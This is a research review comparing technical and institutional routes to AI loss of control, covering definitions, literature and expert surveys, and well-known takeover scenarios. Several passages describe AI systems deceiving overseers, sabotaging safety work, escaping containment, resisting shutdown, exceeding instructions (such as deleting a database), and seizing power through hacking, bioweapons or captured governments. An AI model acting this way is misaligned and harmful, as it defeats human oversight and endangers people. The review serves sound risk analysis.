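# Technical and institutional routes to AI loss of control: which ones AI safety writing emphasises, and what it may underrate

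## What loss of control means, and two kinds of route to it

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The worry is older than the technology. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* in a piece published after his death. Two other pioneers of computing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, raised the same concern. The concern has more recently entered law. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, point to California's Senate Bill 53, which counts loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report.

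Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large panel of specialists, records some who find even human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A less prominent disagreement concerns how loss of control would happen. AI safety writers often describe technical feats, such as an AI breaking into computer networks, designing a pathogen or building new weapons. Critics reply that a shorter route runs through the existing authority of heads of government, military commands and the offices that serve them. Comparing the two routes requires some shared vocabulary, and the standard definitions treat them differently.

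### Two definitions

The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models; the experts who led the drafting assumed between five and fifteen. The 2025 text was still the working document when the signatories met to discuss it on 17 July 2026, a meeting covered in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

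The International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition. In the 2025 edition, loss of control meant that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaces that last condition with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had questioned whether the older definition covered cases where people know how to regain control but doing so would be ruinous. The new definition does cover them. The old phrase is still in use, for instance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

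The two definitions can classify the same incident differently. Stix and colleagues describe a coding AI that wiped a company's entire live database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the Code's definition, since the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple. They used the Report's 2025 text, but the result is the same under the 2026 text.

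The larger case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that evaluation group and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The incident clearly meets the Code's definition. It probably doesn't meet the stricter one, because the hack ended and investigators could then spend six days at OpenAI reconstructing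 it, which suggests that people regained control without intolerable effort or harm.

The stricter definition therefore depends on how hard an incident is to recover from, not on its scale. Both definitions would cover an AI that had copied itself onto computers in dozens of countries, so that removing it meant switching off much of the internet. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes one AI policy practitioner as saying that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically belongs on it. Stix and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees: "deviation" for contained incidents, "bounded" loss of control for those that do great damage but that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes as severe as extinction. The broad sense is more useful for comparing routes because it includes their early stages,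 while the strict sense mostly describes where they end.

Neither definition is neutral between technical and institutional routes. The Code's list of things that may give rise to loss of control includes traits and activities of a model, such as self-replication, deception and power-seeking behaviour, but no offices, mandates or chains of command. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code covers the manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers", but as a separate risk called harmful manipulation. An AI that gained power by misleading a defence minister would fall under both headings, and a reader who looked up only loss of control could miss the part about manipulation.

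The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its section on loss of control to the "active" kind, where an AI undermines human control. A footnote excludes the "passive" kind, where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their control erodes, and refers readers to a section on human autonomy that partly covers it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by contrast, uses the term for both kinds. A count of how often institutional routes come up under "loss of control" therefore depends a good deal on the definition used. These differences in scope don't prove that anyone neglects those routes.

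### Misalignment, scenario, authority and delegation

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, even without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin. Developers can also cause misalignment by rewarding the wrong thing. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers more correct.

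A scenario is a step-by-step causal account of how a bad outcome could happen. Stix and colleagues use a similar test to sort the literature, counting a passage as a scenario if it contains either a detailed narrative of the events leading up to the outcome or a detailed logical argument about how an AI could cause it. By this test, "AI might take over the world" is not a scenario unless it comes with an account, likely or not, of what the AI would need, how it would get it and why nobody would stop it.

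Authority is the recognised right to give orders that others carry out. A general can move a division because the soldiers accept the general's right to order them to. Authority differs from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls permissions, which are an AI's authorisations to do particular things, such as running code, making payments or opening accounts. A trading program can have wide permissions and no authority over anyone. An AI that only drafts memos for a president has hardly any permissions, but its drafts may become orders to an army.

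Delegation means handing a decision, or the work that shapes it, to an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons why people might delegate important decisions: competitive pressure, and strong trust in the AI's judgement. Handing over the decision itself is easy to notice. Handing over the work behind it is harder to spot, since an official still reads the page and signs it, and there is some evidence that such a signature can be a weak check. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they liked AI to begin with. (The task was labelling data. How far the result carries over to a cabinet office is a guess.)

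### Four steps on any route

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: an AI has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. These are conditions, and they come in no particular order. Arranged as a sequence of events, they give a scheme of four steps that fits technical and institutional routes equally well:

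1. An AI acts against human intent.
2. It gains the means to act at scale.
3. It uses them.
4. It resists correction.

An invented example shows where the two routes diverge. Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI to distribute supplies, and its training has gone wrong as in the coin example, so that the AI aims for no *reported* shortages, while the ministry wanted no actual shortages. This first step is the same on both routes.

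On a technical route, the AI has to gain the access it needs by itself. It finds a flaw in the ministry's network, copies itself to computers outside, breaks into the systems where army bases file their reports, and deletes the complaints. When engineers shut down the original, a copy carries on.

On an institutional route, the minister has already ordered every base to follow the AI's allocations. The AI has the means to act from the first day, without hacking anything, because quartermasters obey the minister. It favours bases that report no shortages, so commanders soon learn not to report them. Correction fails here because the figures that would alert the minister come from the AI, and the staff who used to compile them have moved to other jobs.

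The routes differ mainly at the second step, and the later differences mostly follow from that. A system that has broken into computers defends itself by hiding and copying itself, while one that works through an office has the office's ordinary protections, including people's habit of obeying it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, make nearly the same distinction in describing how loss of control could become a catastrophe. In one pathway, people deliberately install a capable AI in a critical system, such as nuclear command, a power grid or finance, and then lose control of that system. In the other, the AI spreads itself through many systems in pursuit of its own goals.

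The institutional route requires less ability from the AI, but it isn't necessarily easier, because it depends on people who can stop cooperating. A minister can withdraw the order and a quartermaster can ignore it, whereas a program copied to a stolen server can run without anyone's consent. Judging which obstacle is greater, the need for more ability or the need for continued cooperation, requires evidence that the four steps alone don't provide.

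### Who ends up in power, and by what means

So far the AI has been the one gaining power. But a person can also use an AI to gain power and, like the AI, may rely on new capabilities or existing authority. Who gains power and how they gain it therefore give four combinations, each illustrated here with an invented example.

| | The means come from new capability | The means come from existing authority |
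|---|---|---|
| **An AI ends up in power** | An AI copies itself to outside computers, takes over power grids and threatens to cut them off. | An AI that prepares a head of government's decisions comes to make them in practice, and ministries and armed forces carry them out. |
| **A person using AI ends up in power** | A small group has an AI design a weapon that no army can counter, and demands surrender. | A president replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that obey. |

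The upper row is AI takeover, in which AI systems, and no human, hold decisive power. The lower row contains AI-enabled coups, in which a person or small group seizes power with AI in place of human supporters. The lower row is not loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, since someone controls the AI. The Code does not clearly include it either. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, "concentration of power" appears only as one example in a long list of possible risks, not among the four that every signatory must assess.

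That distinction matters little to anyone except the new ruler. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around it by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper argues that control is always relative to someone, so one group may be in control while another, in the same situation, has lost it. By that definition, the citizens in the lower row have lost control even though the president's AI does exactly what the president says. The first of the four steps also needs to specify whose intent the AI acts against, because here it acts against the intent of the public or the law but follows the intent of its user.

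Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The table fits this kind of loss less well. Gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less, belongs on the right-hand side because it works through existing institutions. But there is no moment when anyone seizes power, and perhaps nobody holds it at the end.

Real scenarios often mix the two kinds of route. An AI might hack a minister's email, which takes capability, and then blackmail the minister into signing an order, which works only because others obey ministers. Conversely, an AI with a trusted role in government could have the state build it data centres and laboratories that are later used to develop new weapons. Persuasion involves both kinds of route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the capabilities relevant to loss of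 control, but an AI that persuades a head of state gains the use of that person's authority. A rough way to sort such cases is to ask what would happen if everyone stopped taking orders from the office concerned. The blackmailed minister's order would then achieve nothing, while a pathogen already released would go on spreading.

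## What surveys of the literature show about which routes get attention

To test the claim that AI safety writing favours technical routes, someone could collect the published scenarios and count how often the AI gets its power from each source. The two literature reviews that come closest to this had other aims. Stix and colleagues studied what people mean by loss of control, while Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, sought to expose the unstated assumptions behind warnings of AI catastrophe. Both reviews still contain useful evidence. Surveys of experts also provide evidence about what researchers believe, which can differ from what they write about.

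### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues started with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for writing on where AI progress might lead, including work on capabilities "commonly described as control-undermining", and added further titles as they read. The resulting list includes well-known arguments about AI takeover, papers on how to train chatbots, the safety policies of three AI companies and the US government's AI Action Plan. Most of the works don't contain the phrase "loss of control".

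Three filters cut the list down. A work had to contain a scenario, and not just a bare prediction. The scenario then had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which came from the EU's Code of Practice, the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a US Senate bill. Forty scenarios got this far. Finally, the outcome had to be specific enough for the reviewers to estimate its cost in money, and only 12 were. The reviewers grouped those 12 by outcome:

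| Outcome | Scenarios | What happens in the passages that the reviewers quote |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | In one, an AI releases biological weapons and hunts survivors with drones. The other three give little beyond the ending. |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | AIs that run power grids cause blackouts; a cyber-defence AI locks out human administrators. |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | An AI helps terrorist groups make biological weapons; an AI secretly prepares and releases a virus. |
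| War | 1 | A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off an escalation. |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | An AI copies itself onto hacked computers, steals billions of dollars and bribes people. |
| Economic disruption | 1 | People struggle to agree on how to stop an automated "production web". |
| Human manipulation | 1 | An email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful. |

The table sorts scenarios by outcome, which is a poor guide to the route. An AI could cause a pandemic by breaking into a laboratory, or because a health ministry had put it in charge of one. The table therefore supports the critics less than it first seems to, although it lists pathogens and hackers but no parliaments. The reviewers chose to sort by outcome because so many scenarios had "multiple, often cascading, mechanisms" that they found it largely impossible to sort them any other way.

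Their appendix lists all 130 works but describes only the final 12 scenarios, so anyone who wanted to count how many of the 40 involve political or military authority would have to reread the works.

For the 12, the quoted passages allow a rough count. In four, the AI relies mainly on technical feats: the hacking scenario, the two pandemics and the extinction by biological weapons. In another four, people have already put the AI in charge of something, namely a power grid, cyber defences, military drones or a system of production. The email assistant fits neither group, and three of the extinction passages don't explain how the AI got its means. (One of those three begins "In the worst case" and looks like the other ending of the production-web story. If so, the AIs that people put in charge lead by five to four.)

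Technical routes don't dominate on this count, but that result depends heavily on one work. The 12 scenarios come from only eight works, and the grid, cyber-defence and war scenarios all come from Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux's *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025). Judging by its title, they were trying to widen a discussion they found too narrow. Without that work, technical feats lead by four to one, or four to two if the production web counts twice.

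Running a power grid is also different from holding authority over people. Only the war scenario involves an organisation with a chain of command, and even there the AI launches jamming drones itself. None of the 12 passages describes an AI working through a president, a prime minister or a cabinet.

The filters may explain part of that absence. The requirement to put a price on the outcome is a more likely cause than the definitions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), one of the four sources of definitions, counts "passively ceding control" as loss of control, so a story in which ministers gradually hand their decisions to an AI could have passed. But the harm from a cabinet no longer making its own decisions is much harder to price than a war. The war scenario passed because analysts had already estimated that a conflict over Taiwan would cost between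 $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature", although the best-known paper on gradual disempowerment is among their 130 works. They list how to quantify disempowerment that people survive as an open question.

Extinction, by contrast, was easy to price. The reviewers averaged the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000, and got $543.5 trillion. They acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented among the 12 because it was easy to price.

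A scenario can be included even when its cost is hard to estimate, however. For the email assistant, the reviewers assumed that anxiety disorders among American adults would rise by one percentage point, which gave a cost of about $6.3 billion a year. A guess about the cost of a government coming to depend on its AI would have been no more speculative. The reviewers may have been right not to make one, but their sample therefore favours disasters whose monetary cost is easier to estimate.

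AI-enabled coups are missing for a different reason. They would probably not meet any of the four definitions, because someone still controls the AI. None of the 130 titles mentions a coup.

Stix and colleagues observe that existing approaches to loss of control, including those in the Code and the International AI Safety Report, concentrate on an AI's capabilities and propensities. This observation is the clearest support for the premise in this review, more so than the scenario count. Because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would be enough to cause loss of control, Stix and colleagues instead urge policymakers to look at where people deploy AI and what they permit it to do, especially in armed forces, critical infrastructure and AI research. A field's scenarios can therefore be mostly about hacking even when its practical advice is about institutions.

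### What 81 peer-reviewed papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues surveyed a different body of writing. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that used phrases like "rogue AI". They got 233 results, and kept 110 after removing 45 duplicates and reading the abstracts of the rest. At least two of the three authors then read each paper, and they dropped another 29 that didn't meet their criteria, leaving 81.

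Bareis and colleagues asked which material, institutional and economic conditions the surveyed papers discuss on the way to an out-of-control AI, and found that almost none discuss any. The typical paper treats AI as a stand-alone agent whose abilities keep growing. They describe three exceptions. Singler examines how stories of an AI apocalypse affect the way people see themselves. Thorstad argues that improvements in AI will run into limits of resources and physics. Leggett compares out-of-control AI to the corporate economy, which in his view already manipulates individuals better than any human could.

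The literature often discusses an AI's abilities where it might have discussed institutions. Leonard Dung, a philosopher whose work also appears in the Apollo review, supposes that a dangerous AI would have to surpass humans in strategically important areas, such as planning, reasoning speed, persuasion, hacking and science. These are all properties of the AI, separate from whether anyone has given it a job.

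The choice of search terms is a reason to discount this apparently strong support for the premise, because the terms favour a particular way of talking about AI. A paper on how generals use AI advice in a crisis may discuss escalation or command and control without mentioning rogue AI or human extinction. A search of this kind would miss that paper, and the survey would then understate how much the literature covers generals' use of AI.

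Bareis and colleagues also searched only academic databases, although they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They chose peer-reviewed work because it should have faced tougher scrutiny, but they acknowledge that their databases don't cover every view and that critical authors seem to publish elsewhere. Their 81 papers are therefore weak evidence of what appears in forum posts and institute reports, which contain much of the scenario writing. The search was too early to include anything from 2025 or 2026, such as the paper on gradual disempowerment that Apollo reviewed.

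A less obvious problem is that most of the authors' examples of conditions are things the *development* of AI depends on, namely investment, chips, training data, server farms and the political climate, rather than routes by which an AI gains power. A paper could analyse the chip supply in detail and then describe an AI that takes over by hacking. Another could describe an AI that runs a government as its adviser and never mention chips. The first would count as an exception to the authors' finding and the second might not, although only the second describes an institutional route.

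Bareis and colleagues also don't give a number for "almost none". They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to something policymakers should prioritise, so readers with more sympathy for the papers might have found more exceptions. The general pattern is still hard to dismiss, because an institutional route needs offices, staff and people who obey, and a paper that models AI as a lone agent leaves these out.

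### What researchers think is likely

How often writers describe a scenario may not reflect how likely they think it is, and there is little evidence on which scenarios they consider likely. The best-known survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one respondent, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, regrets taking part because the question came "without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. Grace, the lead researcher, replied that it is worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers see existential risk as a concern. That is a fair defence of the survey, but the results don't help compare routes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still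 reports a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

An older survey did compare scenarios. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. Three scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that had accidentally learned to seek influence, and AIs that pursued easily measured goals instead of what people cared about. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

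The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own estimates. The organisers noted that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents did not think it much likelier. More than two thirds had lowered their estimate for that scenario since entering the field. This is a direct sign that, at least in 2020, what people wrote about did not match what they believed.

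The gap is less clearly one between technical and institutional routes, because the survey options, like Apollo's categories, don't separate the two. A superintelligence could win by building weapons or by advising a president. The scenario about easily measured goals is close to the invented example of a supply AI that aims for no reported shortages, and such an AI might work entirely through a ministry.

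Interviews published as *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) show a similar pattern. Takeover by an unaligned AI was the most common account of how AI could cause an existential disaster, but some of the researchers interviewed explicitly rejected its assumptions. Others emphasised instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment and the collapse of human institutions.

The largest recent comparison is by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025 they put 24 kinds of risk to 272 experts in a Delphi study, a method in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100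 billion in losses. Three of the highest-rated risks bear on the two kinds of route:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With practical, affordable safeguards | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

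The experts rated the technical-sounding risks as slightly more probable, but the differences are well within the margins of error and nearly disappear with safeguards. Of the 24 risks, centralisation of power was the second most common top concern. If these experts are typical, people who work on AI risk do not regard concentrated power as a minor issue.

The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used may have lowered this risk's score. It classed an authoritarian takeover as "severe", one level below catastrophic, alongside events that kill up to a million people. Only a global collapse of democracy or an authoritarian "lock-in" counted as catastrophic. An expert who expected AI to help bring about a coup in one country could therefore have given the risk a low chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts using such a scale may find it easier to picture security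 disasters than gradual social change.

These categories don't match routes either. "Dangerous capabilities" includes political strategy and persuasion as well as hacking and weapons design. "Centralisation of power" covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and many of the experts who chose it may have been thinking of technology companies rather than heads of government.

The closest match to an institutional route is a category called loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in it, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities and 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. Yet it was not among the five most severe risks, or the five whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with safeguards in place. Overreliance on AI, a related category, ranked 20th of 24 for severity, though 8th as a top concern. These experts seem to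 know about delegation but to doubt that it will cause a catastrophe by 2030. They may be wrong, and many of them were probably thinking more about patients or consumers handing decisions to AI than about government ministers doing so.

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel from AI ethics and risk management as well as technical research, so it is not a sample of the people who write takeover scenarios. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America. Some had put themselves forward, which may have skewed the panel towards people worried about AI. Writers on loss of control could have a much narrower focus than the panel's interest in power and agency suggests.

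### How far the premise holds

The academic literature on existential risk does emphasise technical routes over institutional ones. It usually describes AI as an agent with abilities and leaves out the organisation using it. Assessments have the same emphasis, concentrating on what AI systems can do and are inclined to do. This emphasis is much less clear in what people in the field believe. Researchers were already dividing their concern among several routes in 2020, and by late 2025 a broad panel rated the risk from centralised power close to the risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

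How common institutional routes appear to be also depends on how they are defined. If they include any case in which people put an AI in charge of something important, concrete scenarios are not rare, although a couple of works supply nearly all the examples in Apollo's sample. The narrower route that critics have in mind, through heads of government, military commands and their offices, is almost absent from Apollo's 12 scenarios. But Apollo's method was likely to remove such scenarios, and the search by Bareis and colleagues was likely to miss them, so their scarcity in the two reviews is weak evidence that they are scarce in the field.

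Apollo's other 28 scenarios would be the natural place to look next. They met the criterion for loss of control and failed only the economic one, so if the literature includes scenarios in which AIs gain power through cabinets and general staffs, some of them are probably among these 28.

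## How a takeover by technical means is supposed to work

Counting scenarios doesn't show what each one depends on. One that ends with an engineered pathogen, for example, may first require a president's approval. Four accounts of AI takeover have been particularly influential: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), the detailed forecast *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe similar attacks but differ greatly in what the AI needs from people beforehand.

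### A secret build-up, then a strike

In a scenario described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI at first depends on its programmers for every improvement. Once it becomes better than they are at designing AI, it begins to improve itself. It soon excels at every strategically important skill, including planning, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology. It then prepares in secret, acting cooperatively so that nobody worries. If its makers have kept it off the internet, it persuades them to connect it or finds a technical way out. Once outside, it can acquire money and computers and develop weapons. When it is strong enough to win openly, it stops pretending to cooperate and attacks.

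This AI needs few people: its programmers, whoever guards its connection to the outside world, and perhaps some hired workers. None of them has to hold any office. Bostrom's book, the best known on the subject, also mentions that an AI could instead hijack political processes, manipulate markets or take over existing weapons. So the book includes an institutional route, but Bostrom passes over it mainly because he suspects it would be needlessly slow compared with machinery that works at molecular speed.

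Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a shorter story. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as able as people across most intellectual work, starts with internet access and a mastery of biology far beyond any scientist's. It gets commercial laboratories and one unwitting helper, whom it has bribed or persuaded, to make the parts of a microscopic factory. The factory makes self-replicating machines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at the same time. Nobody tries to correct the AI because nobody notices anything wrong beforehand. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning the least that such an AI could do.

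The AI depends on the laboratories and the helper but has no authority over them. They fill an order because a customer has paid for it, and the plan involves no official whose orders anyone could refuse.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who is the institute's president, describe a takeover in which the AI needs people for longer. A fictional company, Galvanic, builds an AI called Sable, which copies itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control. Sable steals and earns money, and recruits human helpers. It still needs humanity because there are too few robots to keep the world running, so it causes a pandemic that leaves many survivors with cancer. Hospitals and governments then turn to AI for treatments, and robots take over the work of people who have died or fallen ill. Sable becomes capable enough to do without people only later, when it has far more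 computing power.

The pandemic is a technical feat, but Sable benefits from it partly through institutions, because sick and short-staffed societies choose to give AI more chips, more robots and more responsibility.

### Seven decisions before the attack

*AI 2027* is the only one of the four whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. Its five authors, among them the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, and the takeover happens in the one where the United States keeps racing China. (They have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of such AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.)

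By September 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. It wants to continue its research and gain influence, and cares almost nothing for what people want. It also runs much of the company's daily operations, including its cybersecurity. An earlier and weaker model, Agent-2, could probably have broken into outside servers and survived there on its own. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will trust it to design its successor as long as it seems loyal.

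From then on, people with authority make one decision after another in the AI's favour:

1. In October 2027, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.
2. In November, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in business, lobbying and military research. Agent-4 has secretly designed this successor to serve Agent-4's own interests.
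3. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and the President carries on with the race.
4. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons. They overcome their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop and speed up its deployment in the armed forces. China's AI makes the same case in Beijing.
5. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. By the end of the year these zones produce a million robots a month.
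6. In 2029, the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which secretly inherits the aims of both.
7. In early 2030, the successor gets permission to expand the robot economy into areas where people live.

In *AI 2027*, the AI attacks in mid-2030, releasing biological weapons and sending drones after the survivors. But the scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. That month is two and a half years before the attack, and the robot factories and new weapons don't exist yet. By then, Agent-5 already has access to the country's leaders. Cabinet members, leading members of Congress and military leaders talk to it for hours a day, and it is on its way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials.

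In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at this point, but people might still manage to shut the AI down, so it prefers the safer route of working through the existing political establishment. Bostrom, by contrast, sets the institutional route aside because it is slow.

Agent-5 wins this trust partly through its abilities. It gives better advice than any human and makes sure that the committee never sees alarming evidence. But a note in *AI 2027* says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. On that account, this part of the takeover requires officials who already want to believe that the AI is safe and who are worried about China, but it doesn't require superhuman persuasion.

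In the other ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. *AI 2027* assumes the company can simply do this. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario, departs from *AI 2027* here because such a capable AI might plausibly not "go down without a fight". If that is right, the authority to order a shutdown matters less than the first of the seven decisions suggests, and the AI's capability matters earlier in the story.

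The table marks what each step mainly rests on.

| | What the AI starts with | How it gains the means to act at scale | How it uses them | How it prevents correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Superintelligence*** | **Capability:** it is better than its makers at designing AI | **Capability:** it improves itself, gets out and secretly develops weapons | **Capability:** it strikes openly | **Capability:** it feigns obedience, then destroys the opposition |
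| ***AGI Ruin*** | **Capability:** internet access and superhuman biology | **Capability:** paid suppliers and an unwitting helper make its first machines | **Capability:** the machines kill everyone at once | **Capability:** nobody notices until it is over |
| ***If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*** | **Capability:** it copies itself out of the company | **Both:** it steals money and causes a pandemic; institutions then hand it work and computers | **Capability:** it becomes far more capable and no longer needs people | **Both:** it hides its copies, and survivors depend on AI for treatment |
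| ***AI 2027*** | **Both:** it is a superhuman researcher, and its company relies on it | **Authority:** officials, commanders and governments give it autonomy, weapons and factories | **Capability:** biological weapons and drones | **Both:** it subverts the monitoring, and officials trust it |

A few of these labels are debatable. For example, hospitals that ask an AI for cures are delegating work to it, which is less than giving it command over anyone. The column on use is unambiguous, because the final attack is technical in all four scenarios. People remember the final attack, so *AI 2027* can be mistaken for a story about a bioweapon.

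### Who runs the power stations?

Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all of these. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. Any scenario in which it survives is incomplete without an account of what would run the power stations and chip factories and make repairs.

This explains much of the nanotechnology in the older scenarios. Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, gives the reasons in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Microscopic machines that copy themselves could multiply unseen within weeks, without human workers, and could give the AI better computers than today's chips. They would then kill everyone too fast for anyone to retaliate. An AI with ordinary robots would have none of these advantages. People could see its factories being built and bomb them. It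 would also depend on a few data centres, which are vulnerable to airstrikes, sabotage and power cuts. In that respect it would be more fragile than humans, who can live without a constant supply of electricity.

Many readers find both nanotechnology and vastly superhuman intelligence improbable, and a story that needs both more improbable still. Turchin therefore assumes that neither is possible and asks whether an AI could still kill everyone. He thinks it could, in three steps:

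1. The AI takes power in one country, using social manipulation and human collaborators.
2. It builds a large robotic infrastructure there.
3. It attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

Without nanotechnology, the scenario therefore starts with the AI taking control of a government. Turchin suggests it could do this by advising a puppet candidate who wins an election, running a system of electronic government, or staging a military coup. He doubts that anyone would put an AI directly in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who run nuclear forces are very cautious and would worry about hacking. But an AI that already ruled a country would get the country's nuclear weapons anyway.

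He also argues that an AI able to take over one country wouldn't take over all the others in the same way, because governments differ. It might work as a secret adviser in North Korea and through an elected puppet in the United States, and it would be hard to run such different operations at the same time. Taking countries one at a time would also give rival AIs time to take over countries of their own. This is a real drawback of the institutional route, which *AI 2027* partly avoids by having the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal.

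The first step is the weak point, because Turchin covers the capture of an entire state in a few sentences and doesn't explain how the puppet wins or why ministers and generals go along. His timeline for the second step is also doubtful. He estimates that building the infrastructure might take about a year, yet says it must grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. If a robot economy began at a thousandth of that size and doubled every year, it would need about ten years to reach it, and for most of that time it would be far too large to hide. Turchin concedes that hiding it could be difficult.

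*AI 2027* has a better answer on both counts. It estimates that its robot economy would take about a year to double if it were fully autonomous, based partly on car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. The robot economy grows faster than that because it trades with the human economy and starts by converting existing factories, much as countries did in the Second World War. Nobody has to hide it, because governments asked for the factories, investors put in trillions of dollars, and displaced workers help build them for very high pay.

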